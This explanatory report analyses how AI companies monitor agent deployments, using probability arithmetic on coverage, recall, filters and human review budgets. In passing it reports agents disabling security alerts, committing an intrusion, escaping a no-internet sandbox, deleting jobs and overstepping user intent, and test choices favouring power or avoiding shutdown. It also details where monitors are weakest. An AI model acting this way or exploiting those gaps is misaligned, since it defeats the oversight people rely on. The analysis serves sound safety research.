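# How much of what AI agents do is monitored, and whether individual failures are noticed at scale

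## What it means to monitor a deployment of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions with little or no human help. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might search the code, edit some files, run the tests, and try again if they fail. Companies now run very large numbers of these agents. Most of the work is harmless, but now and then an agent deletes something it should have left alone, or works around a restriction and then misreports what it did. Monitoring means reviewing what agents do to find such cases. People can read only a tiny part of the activity, so other AI models do most of the reviewing.

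### Agents and the records they leave

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call a scaffold, sends the model the user's instruction. The model returns reasoning and usually a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or somebody stops it. An episode is one full run of an agent on one task. The transcript is the stored record of the episode's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

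Transcripts grow long because they include everything, such as the text of each file the agent opens and the error messages from a failed test, which can run to thousands of lines. Anthropic wrote in the *Alignment Risk Update* for its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that its staff often used the model for tasks lasting hours or a day. To check whether a monitor could handle long transcripts, the company padded test transcripts with up to 400,000 tokens of harmless activity. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the padding could reach about 300,000 words, or around 600 printed pages. When an episode exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary and continues. An agent may also start other agents on parts of its task, each with its own log.

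The best public figures on how much work AI agents do cover internal use at two AI companies and leave out the agents that customers run. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the internal platform that Anthropic uses most had about 30,000 agents running at any given moment in August 2026. They worked on research and engineering tasks and made more than a billion decisions that month. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, a figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that they generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that output.

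Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues inferred it from two numbers the company does give. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. Thirty thousand agents running around the clock work about five million hours a week, which leaves only three to six minutes per transcript. Either most runs are far shorter than the day-long tasks or Anthropic's count splits long episodes into many transcripts, and probably both are true. The percentage of transcripts flagged therefore can't be read as the percentage of episodes flagged.

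Reviewers look for misaligned episodes, in which the agent knowingly or recklessly acts against what its user or developer intended. Honest mistakes do not count, though they can be hard to tell apart from misalignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. Somebody has to judge from the transcript whether the agent misread the instruction or was reckless.

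### From the log to a human reader

Several things must go right before a person learns that an agent has misbehaved in a misaligned episode, and the first is that the company stores the transcript. In April 2026 Anthropic was logging every episode from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most episodes from evaluations. Someone still has to check a stored transcript, and that may happen much later or not at all. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's staff found out in August 2026 about an intrusion that a Claude model had committed in January. They then searched about 481 million stored transcripts for similar incidents. A search like this, for a kind of failure that nobody caught when it happened, is a retrospective scan.

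The next step is selecting which activity to monitor. A monitor is an automated reviewer, usually another language model, that reads agent activity and flags what looks wrong. Running one takes computing power, so a company may have it read only a sample. The sampling rate often depends on the surface, meaning how the agent is run, such as through a coding tool, a programming interface or an evaluation system. A company can also select activity that looks suspicious. OpenAI uses classifiers that need little computing power to look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they pick out, plus a random 5 percent of the rest in case they missed something. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic skip this filtering and go straight to a model that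 reads them.

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor reads, and the figure means little without its unit. If a monitor samples a quarter of an agent's actions at random, it covers 25 percent of actions, but it has about a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of sampling at least one action from a ten-action episode. Each sampled action also comes with the conversation that led up to it, so the monitor reads more of the text than the sampling rate suggests. Anthropic samples one large class of tool calls at 25 percent, and roughly half of all tokens from its agent scaffolds reach that monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentator's site. A monitor that reads only the first half of an episode still misses what the agent did afterward.

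Monitors also differ in what they receive as input. Anthropic's April document describes one that received only what the agent's model had written, including its reasoning, and another that also received the prompt, with the user's instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. A command that deletes a folder may look the same whether or not the user asked for it, so a monitor needs the prompt to tell the difference.

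A monitor can miss a misaligned episode or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of misaligned episodes that a monitor flags among those it reads. Nobody knows how many misaligned episodes a real deployment contains, so companies estimate recall on planted examples. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these "synthetic attacks" as transcripts that testers construct to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. The less the planted examples resemble real cases, the less reliable the estimate. The monitor that read only the model's own output flagged 96 percent of one set of stealthy planted conversations, but 72 percent of a set of single replies with misaligned reasoning.

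The false positive rate is the share of harmless episodes that a monitor flags. The same monitor flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary internal traffic, which is close to its false positive rate if nearly all of that traffic was harmless. Even low rates can produce many flags, as with Anthropic's 100,000 flags a week, which come from a rate of only one or two per thousand.

No team reads 100,000 transcripts a week, so a second automated stage filters out most flags before people see them. In April the filter for one of Anthropic's monitors dropped 95 percent of flags and condensed the rest into summaries for researchers. To test it, staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter passed on four. Five cases are too few to say much about how often the filter drops flags it should keep. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large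 numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the filter dropped them, probably because it focused on more serious kinds of risk.

People review the flagged transcripts that remain, limited by the review budget, which is the number they can read in a given time. At Anthropic it is about 50 a week, or one for every 2,000 flags. Careful reading is slow and expensive even with AI help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an outside investigation in which METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, studied how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They went through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The onsite work took six days instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage fees.

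The last step is escalation. The person who reads the transcript must decide that what it shows is serious and pass it to somebody who can act, for instance by reversing the damage or changing how the company trains the model.

A failure reaches somebody who can act on it only if it gets through every step, so the chance of that is the product of the chances at each step. This overall chance can be low even when the monitors have high recall. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing all the steps together. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all agent activity and report the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. By their account, no company has yet published a comparable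 test of its human reviewers.

### Offline and live monitoring

The pipeline at Anthropic is an example of offline monitoring, which reviews actions after the agent has carried them out. It can find a failure and help repair the damage, but it cannot prevent the action. Live monitoring takes place during an episode, early enough to block an action or stop the run. Mint reports that every action on Anthropic's main internal platform passes through a live monitor before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and that this monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. For a billion decisions in a month, that is about 21,000 blocked actions.

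Monitoring is live if it happens while the agent is still running, even if it doesn't block actions in advance. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, when the agent had already got out but the run was still going. A person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues use this case to distinguish three delays: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. The third delay took up most of the time. Offline review at Anthropic is slower, and the company says only that people almost always get to a transcript within a week of its creation.

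The person who gave the agent its task can also notice problems, but seldom seems to watch it work. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely followed their agents in real time, apparently because they assigned small, quick tasks and could check the result at the end. Such a check catches bad work more readily than bad conduct, since a user who reads the finished code may never open the transcript that shows how the agent produced it. Companies still learn of some failures this way. Anthropic's means of detection include code reviews by colleagues, customer complaints and social media posts.

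### Three meanings of "noticed"

How well monitoring works matters most for context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under particular inputs or circumstances. A model with this fault can pass nearly every test before release and still act badly in some real situations. Anthropic therefore relies less on testing for it and more on monitoring real use. Some argue that such misalignment would cause many small, visible failures before it did serious harm, partly because training had never taught the model to hide it. This argument depends on someone seeing those failures, and "seeing" can mean at least three things.

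One question is whether the transcript of a particular failure gets through every monitoring step to a person. At a large company, people may well never see most failures, because they read so few transcripts.

A monitoring system can miss one failure and still catch another of the same kind. If agents fail in the same way a thousand times, monitors and filters can miss or discard nearly all of the cases, and a reviewer may still see one. Reviewers are less likely to see a failure that happens only once or twice. OpenAI warns that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic.

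Monitoring also depends on whether anyone recognises a kind of failure as a problem. A reviewer can read a strange transcript, dismiss it as a one-off and move on. Recognition is hardest for failures that nobody had thought to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, observes that these "unknown unknowns" arise only once a model meets the full range of real use. OpenAI did recognise some failures it had not anticipated. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new types of failure that the company's tests had not caught, and that OpenAI paused access to the model as a result. Recognition also depends on how much effort people spend on each case. Anthropic says its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path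 to a major incident.

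## How the chance of noticing a failure depends on scale

Simple probability shows how often agents must fail in the same way before a person is likely to notice. In a hypothetical deployment, agents run 10 million episodes a week, and 100 of these, or one in 100,000, are misaligned and involve the same kind of failure.

### One misaligned episode

The chance that a person notices one misaligned episode, p, is the product of its chances at the main monitoring steps:

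p = coverage × recall × filter survival × recognition

Recognition means that the person who opens the transcript sees what went wrong. Each factor is the chance that an episode passes one step, given that it passed the earlier ones. Filter survival, for instance, is the share of correctly flagged misaligned episodes that the filter keeps, which can differ greatly from the share of all flags it keeps.

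Suppose the monitor reads 0.2 percent of episodes and flags 80 percent of the misaligned ones among them. The filter keeps half of those flags. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers have time to read everything the filter keeps, and that they recognise the problem in 90 percent of those misaligned cases. Then p, the chance that a given misaligned episode is noticed, is 0.002 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.00072, or about one in 1,400.

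Because the factors multiply, the smallest one leaves the most room for improvement. A monitor with perfect recall would raise p by only a quarter, whereas reading 0.4 percent of episodes would double it. Reading all episodes would raise p 500-fold, to 0.36.

Veterinary epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for animal diseases. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* (Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk, 2008) models how authorities would find brucellosis, a bacterial disease that makes sheep and goats abort. It estimates that a Swiss farmer who saw several abortions would call a vet 20 percent of the time, that the vet would take a sample 50 percent of the time, and that the laboratory test would work 95 percent of the time. The chance of all three happening is 9.5 percent. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the disease is common and people are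 more alert to it, the chance is about 31 percent. The laboratory test was equally good in both countries, so the difference came entirely from the farmers and vets. The figures for their behaviour came from expert judgement, and monitoring AI agents has a similar weakness, because a company can test its monitor on thousands of planted transcripts but has far less data on what its reviewers overlook.

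### Many episodes of the same kind

If each of n misaligned episodes has the same chance p, and the outcome for one doesn't affect the others, the chance that people miss all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that someone notices at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 misaligned episodes a week and a p of 0.00072, the chance of noticing at least one in a given week is about 7 percent. The chance reaches 95 percent when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. Here that is about 4,200 misaligned episodes, which would take 42 weeks to accumulate. With full coverage, seven are enough, and the deployment produces that many in half a day.

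If the deployment grows tenfold while the failure rate and the coverage stay the same, there are 1,000 misaligned episodes a week, and the chance that someone notices at least one rises from 7 to 51 percent. The chance of noticing any particular episode is still 0.00072. Growth helps the company discover that a kind of failure exists, but the number of unnoticed failures also rises, from about 100 to about 1,000 a week.

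The result depends on the failures being alike. If the 100 misaligned episodes were 100 different failures, the company would still have a 7 percent chance of noticing one of them, but noticing that one would not reveal the other 99. A failure that happens only once has a chance p of being noticed, however large the deployment is.

The probability that a monitoring system notices a failure therefore depends on how many failures there are. Animal-health authorities make this dependence explicit. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease*, a European report on an infection of deer, defines the sensitivity of surveillance as the average probability of detecting at least one infected animal, given that the disease is present at or above a specified prevalence. Similarly, a claim that monitoring would "very likely" catch a kind of misalignment is incomplete unless it specifies how often that misalignment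 occurs.

### False alarms and the review budget

Full coverage looked excellent in the example because the example included no false alarms. If the monitor read all 10 million episodes and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it would produce about 10,000 false flags a week alongside 80 true ones, so only about one flag in 126 would be real.

People tend to expect far better from a monitor with such low error rates, because they overlook how rare the thing it looks for is. Psychologists and statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains it with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive still has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Bayes' theorem gives the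 general rule. If r is the share of episodes that are misaligned, then

share of flags that are true = (r × recall) / (r × recall + (1 − r) × false positive rate)

When r is tiny, the share of flags that are true depends mostly on the false positive rate and hardly at all on recall. Axelsson calculated this for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can raise a false alarm on no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only from 66 to 58 percent. For half its flags to be true, the monitor in the invented deployment could wrongly flag no more than one harmless episode in 125,000.

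The same imbalance makes the absence of a flag look more reassuring than it is. Of the episodes the monitor doesn't flag, 99.9998 percent are harmless, compared with 99.999 percent of all episodes.

Axelsson expected that a security officer who mostly saw false alarms would soon ignore all alarms. Computer security had no experiments on this at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. If he was right, the recognition factor falls as the share of false flags rises, rather than staying at 0.9. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar worry about the company's coding agent, which by default asks users for permission before running commands. Users approved 93 percent of the requests, and the company says people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. Most of those requests were presumably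 harmless, so the 93 percent doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

The other constraint is reviewers' time. Suppose people can read 50 transcripts a week, roughly the number at Anthropic. If they pick at random from the 10,080 flags, they will read an average of 0.4 truly misaligned transcripts a week, or one every two and a half weeks. A second-stage filter can greatly increase that number, even if it discards many true flags. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, Anthropic's second stage cuts false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it lost most of the true ones. If the filter in the example cuts false flags 185-fold and loses half the true flags, 54 false and 40 true ones remain. Fifty random picks from these would include about 21 misaligned transcripts, over fifty times as many as before.

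| | 10 million episodes, no filter | 10 million episodes, with filter | 100 million episodes, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned episodes | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True flags left for people | 80 | 40 | 400 |
| False flags left for people | 10,000 | 54 | 540 |
| Transcripts people read | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Misaligned episodes among them | 0.4 | 21 | 21 |
| Share of misaligned episodes people see | 0.4% | 21% | 2% |

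The last column shows the effect of growth when the number of reviews stays fixed. People still see about 21 misaligned episodes a week, so they are unlikely to overlook a common kind of failure, but the share they see falls from 21 to 2 percent. The chance of recognising a failure that happens only once falls from about 19 percent in the smaller deployment (0.8 × 0.5 × 50/94 × 0.9) to about 2 percent in the larger one. To keep that chance the same, the company needs ten times as many reviewers. A better filter alone isn't enough. Even one that removed every false flag and kept all 800 true ones would raise the chance only to about 4.5 percent, because people would still read just 50 of the 800. These figures pessimistically assume that reviewers pick flags at random. A filter that ranks flags by seriousness can put the worst cases first, but that helps only with failures the filter rates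 as serious.

The budget also limits how much the company gains from monitoring more episodes. Without a filter, monitoring about 0.5 percent of episodes produces 50 flags a week, which is as many as people can read. Monitoring more episodes produces more flags but doesn't increase the number of true cases people see. With the filter, they reach this limit when about 53 percent of episodes are monitored.

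A filter works so well because it checks the same evidence a second time. If a second monitor had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would keep 64 of the 80 true flags and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones, so 86 percent of the remaining flags would be real. Another way to handle false alarms is to wait before acting on them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long a defender should wait, as a compromise between responding to every alarm and ignoring them all. A monitoring system for agents might similarly hold a weak flag until the same agent triggers another one. This would suit offline review better than live monitoring, where a delay lets the action go through.

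### Calls, episodes and campaigns

If a company samples 0.2 percent of episodes, the monitor reads one episode in 500 from beginning to end. If the company instead samples 0.2 percent of calls (single requests to the model), the monitor has an 86 percent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of reading at least one call from a 1,000-call episode, but only a 2 percent chance for a ten-call episode.

On average, though, the monitor reads only two of the 1,000 calls, which may show only an agent opening files. If the misconduct takes up five calls, the sample has about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. A company could therefore truthfully report that its monitor had read part of 86 percent of its longest episodes, even though it had read the relevant calls in very few of them.

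If each sampled call includes the conversation that led up to it, misconduct halfway through the episode appears in the context of all 500 later calls, and the chance that the monitor receives it rises to 63 percent. The monitor still has to spot a few bad actions far back in the text, and the scaffold may already have replaced them with a summary. For misconduct in the last call, the chance stays at 0.2 percent because no later call includes it.

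False positive rates also depend on the unit being judged. Suppose a monitor judges every call separately and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It will raise at least one false flag in 63 percent of harmless 1,000-call episodes. Similarly, in Axelsson's network, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 means ten false alarms a day if the detector judges a million records separately, but one a day if it judges them in 100,000 groups of ten.

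Whether a company samples calls or episodes also affects its estimate of how common misalignment is. Sampling calls picks long episodes far more often than short ones, so estimating the share of misaligned episodes requires correcting for each episode's chance of selection. The deer surveillance report uses two-stage sampling, which selects groups and then individuals within them. A company could likewise select episodes at random and then read all, or a fixed number, of the calls in each.

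Sometimes a reviewer can't spot a failure even by reading a whole episode. Human users can run a cyberattack campaign in which no single request looks harmful. According to ai.rud.is, this is one reason Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. The company says it has caught several attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests. Agents that divide a task among themselves could cause the same problem without anyone intending it, since each agent's log may look harmless by itself.

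### What a clean sample rules out

Reviewers often read a sample of transcripts and find nothing wrong. If they chose m transcripts at random, and a share r of all transcripts is misaligned, the chance of finding no misaligned ones is (1 − r)ᵐ. This drops below 5 percent once r exceeds about 3/m, so they can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read of operations with no reported complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. The paper calls it Hanley's formula, after Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

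If 50 transcripts picked at random from the invented deployment are all clean, they rule out only misalignment rates above 6 percent, so there could still be up to 600,000 misaligned episodes a week. A clean sample of 20,000, which is 0.2 percent of the total, lowers that limit to 1,500 a week. Both limits assume that every misaligned episode in the sample is recognised. If the monitor, the filter and the reviewers together recognise only 36 percent of them, the second limit rises to about 4,200. This is also the number of misaligned episodes needed for a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one, because both figures come from the same equation.

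The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. If the previous model misbehaved in one episode in 100,000, seeing no misbehavior in 20,000 episodes is no reason to assume a rate fifteen times higher for its successor. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and argues for using everything already known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. This could easily happen with p if a company multiplied the worst plausible values for recall, filter survival and recognition. The result would be far more pessimistic than any one of the tests justified.

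The rule also fails when the sample isn't random. If people read 50 flagged transcripts and all are harmless, they have learned something about the monitor's flags but very little about the episodes it didn't flag, because a monitor that can't detect some kind of failure will never flag it, however common it is. In Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million stored transcripts, an initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had picked out. Any conclusion about the other 472 million depends on how often the scan missed a real case. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about, but this is weak evidence that the scan missed few real cases, because a scan that caught only 47 percent of them would still find four out of four about one time in twenty.

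A random sample can also be unrepresentative. Transcripts from January provide little evidence about a model released in June. Twenty thousand nearly identical episodes from one customer provide much less information about a deployment than 20,000 drawn from across it.

A monitor that made no mistakes on 13,000 harmless test transcripts might still raise mostly false alarms in use if the failures it looks for are very rare. *The First Positive*, a paper on testing for very rare conditions, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test with no false positives in 13,000 trials. If the test's false positive rate were truly zero, every positive result would be correct. If the rate were one in 13,000, only 4.9 percent would be. By the rule of three, zero false positives in 13,000 trials is compatible with a rate as high as three in 13,000, at which fewer than 2 percent of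 positive results would be correct.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

All these calculations depend on the number of misaligned episodes, which nobody knows. Testing a model before release gives a poor estimate of that number when failures are rare. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the expected number of failures in N random tests is N times the failure's probability. For the invented deployment, 10,000 tests would find an average of 0.1 failures.

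Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of a small test set. A prompt that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one if the model answers it a thousand times. They therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance q that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Prompts differ widely, so the chance that at least one of n prompts leads to the behaviour is

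1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

This formula gives the chance that a failure happens at all, though it has the same form as the one for noticing. That chance can be high even when every q is low. The few prompts with the highest q usually account for much of it, so the method concentrates on those. The researchers convert each q to −log(−log q) and plot the ten highest values in the test set against the logarithm of how rare prompts with values that high are. The points tend to lie near a straight line, which the researchers extend to predict the highest q in a much larger set.

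In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all the settings in which Jones and colleagues forecast the danger of the riskiest prompt, their method underestimated it in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole test set. To test the method on misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for an application, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test set had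 pushed that chance above half, which is when a forecast is most needed.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are very different from what an agent does over a day of work. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase, and the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts they were predicting, whereas real users find new uses for a model after release. They suggest applying the method to live traffic, where the highest elicitation probability so far would show how close a model is to some behaviour before anyone has seen it happen. That would be valuable because transcripts can reveal a failure only after it has occurred. But measuring the probability requires rerunning the same situation many times, which takes far more computation for a long episode with tools than for a single answer.

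Other researchers make the rare event more common and then correct for that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of the model, collecting its harmful answers, and weighting each by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is a million times less likely from the original, the original's rate is about one in two million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes a related approach and argues that if a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Eshra and colleagues instead break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A one-in-a-million outcome, for example, can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, which is common enough to measure.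 They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured runaway length and repetition in answers to artificial prompts, and they warn against reading their results as rates in real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI method that stays closer to real use. It takes conversations from earlier deployments, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the result. OpenAI can then compare its forecast with what users encounter after release. However, rare failures still require a large sample. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300,000 replays, and a monitor with a 0.1 percent false positive rate would raise about 300 false flags in that many replays. Tool use is the hardest case because a faithful replay may have to reconstruct files and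 systems that have since changed, so companies still have to guess how many failures occur in long agent episodes.

### Where the averages mislead

Two very different monitors can both have a recall of 80 percent. One has an 80 percent chance of flagging each misaligned episode, whatever the kind of failure. The other always flags four kinds of failure out of five and never flags the fifth. Both get the same score on a test with equal numbers of planted examples of each kind. At full coverage, with enough people to read everything the monitor flags, the chance of missing all 100 misaligned episodes is 0.64¹⁰⁰ with the first monitor, or less than one in a billion billion. With the second it is about 20 percent, and it would be the same for a million episodes, because a kind of failure that the monitor never flags is missed however often it happens.

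Real monitors probably fall in between. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code gives a rough idea of where. A classifier checks risky actions before they run, starting with a quick yes-or-no pass. A slower pass then reasons about anything the first one flags. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, adding the slower pass cut the share of harmless actions that the system blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share that the system missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both passes could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

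In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this to cover overwriting the code's shared history. A hundred agents that overstep in this way would produce a hundred similar misses, so the reason for the misses matters more here than their number. The slower pass also receives the same input as the quick one except for the final instruction, so there is little reason to treat its errors as independent.

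Mowshowitz is concerned that some kinds of failure may never reach a person if the mistakes made by Anthropic's offline filter follow a pattern. If the filter discards true flags more or less at random, enough will get through. An agent's own reasoning can mislead a monitor in the same way every time. Reviewers can also repeat a mistake, because if they have all learned to regard a certain behaviour as harmless, they will dismiss it however often they see it.

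Coverage causes a different problem, because the average over all traffic may not apply to the misaligned episodes. Suppose half of the 10 million episodes run through a coding tool, where the monitor reads 25 percent, and half through a programming interface, where it reads 0.2 percent. Average coverage is 12.6 percent. If the 100 misaligned episodes are spread evenly, the chance of noticing at least one is about 99 percent, the same as if coverage were uniform, still assuming that people can read everything the filter keeps. But if all 100 happen on the programming interface, the chance is 7 percent, because monitoring the coding tool doesn't help catch them.

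Hadorn and colleagues found an extreme case of this in their model of Swiss flocks. They assumed that a farmer would call a vet only after more than one abortion. Flocks of fewer than 20 animals, about 81 percent of all Swiss flocks, would have at most one, so their chance of detection was zero. Better vets or tests would not have changed that. AI companies may face the same problem if failures are most common where they monitor least. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026 all happened on a surface where its monitor sampled 0.2 percent of the traffic.

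## How much of their own agents' work AI companies review

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more than other AI companies about how they monitor the agents their own staff use. Anthropic gives sampling rates for different kinds of traffic, and OpenAI lists the workloads its monitors cover in full. Both companies changed their systems several times in 2026, so every figure needs a date. Google DeepMind has described a prototype that reviewed about a million coding tasks. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison by a Spanish-language technology news site, says DeepMind doesn't specify which parts of its monitoring plan are in use.

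### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the most detailed figures and describes the company's systems as of July 15. The report assesses how likely Anthropic's models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and an appendix explains how the company monitors internal use. Mowshowitz provides a condensed version of the monitoring scheme.

Two Claude models act as offline monitors. Opus 4.6 reads only completions (the monitored model's output), while Opus 4.8 also reads the prompts. The share each monitor reads depends on the type of traffic. In the table, "extended thinking" is a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last column is calculated for an agent that makes 20 calls of the given type, assuming the company samples each call independently.

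| Traffic from most internal users | Monitor | Share the monitor reads | Chance it reads at least one of 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6, completions only | All | 100% |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, completions only | 5% | 64% |
| Calls from the most common coding scaffolds in which a tool call might have a significant effect | Opus 4.8, prompts and completions | 25% | 99.7% |
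| Other traffic through the programming interface, with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompts and completions | 0.2% | 4% |
| All traffic | Opus 4.8, prompts and completions | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.4% |

When an agent in a common coding tool uses extended thinking, Opus 4.6 reads everything the agent writes. Opus 4.8, the better-informed monitor, reads everything Opus 4.6 flags. It also reads 25 percent of the agent's work whether or not Opus 4.6 flags it.

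Coverage is much lower when an employee runs an agent through the API with their own script. If the agent makes 20 calls, there is a 96 percent chance that Opus 4.8 samples none of them. Opus 4.8 might still receive a call if Opus 4.6 sampled and flagged it.

Anthropic hasn't published how much traffic falls into each row, so these rates can't be combined into an overall coverage figure. If a hypothetical company had nine tenths of its agent calls in the 25 percent row and one tenth in the 0.2 percent row, Opus 4.8 would sample about 22.5 percent of all calls. With the proportions reversed, it would sample about 2.7 percent. According to Diario TI, Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use happens on monitored surfaces, but it gives no percentage. The closest figure to a total is the estimate that roughly half of all agent-scaffold tokens reach Opus 4.8, but this leaves out agents that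 staff run in other ways.

The scheme also covers only "most" internal users and omits some kinds of non-coding work, although Anthropic logs most of that traffic and could search it later. According to ai.rud.is, offline monitoring also didn't reach every employee or all use of computing clusters with sensitive resources. Anthropic can't scan work retrospectively if it kept no log. After one unlogged agent deleted a large number of jobs, the company believed the deletion was a mistake but had no transcript to confirm it.

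Mowshowitz also objects that the monitors appear to skip steps in which an agent calls no tools, on the theory that such steps can't do any damage. But an agent may use those steps to plan or to persuade the user of something. Mowshowitz would give every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. The 0.02 percent sample of all traffic resembles this proposal, but Anthropic doesn't apply the rate consistently, and at that rate a company would need about 15,000 steps of the same kind for a 95 percent chance of sampling even one.

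What the monitors look for matters as well as what they read. Anthropic's monitors look for:

- severe violations of the user's intent, or deception of the user
- actions that weaken the company's security or the safety of future models
- deliberate sabotage of the task
- attempts to make agents harder to observe
- anything that contributes to one of eight routes to catastrophe in the risk report, such as back doors in code

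Mowshowitz suggests also flagging anything the monitor can't explain. That would produce more false alarms, but people would be more likely to see a failure that nobody had thought to list.

### The human review budget

After the second-stage filter, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes, roughly the same as a transcript. If Pistillo and colleagues are right that the company produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, people read about one in one to two million.

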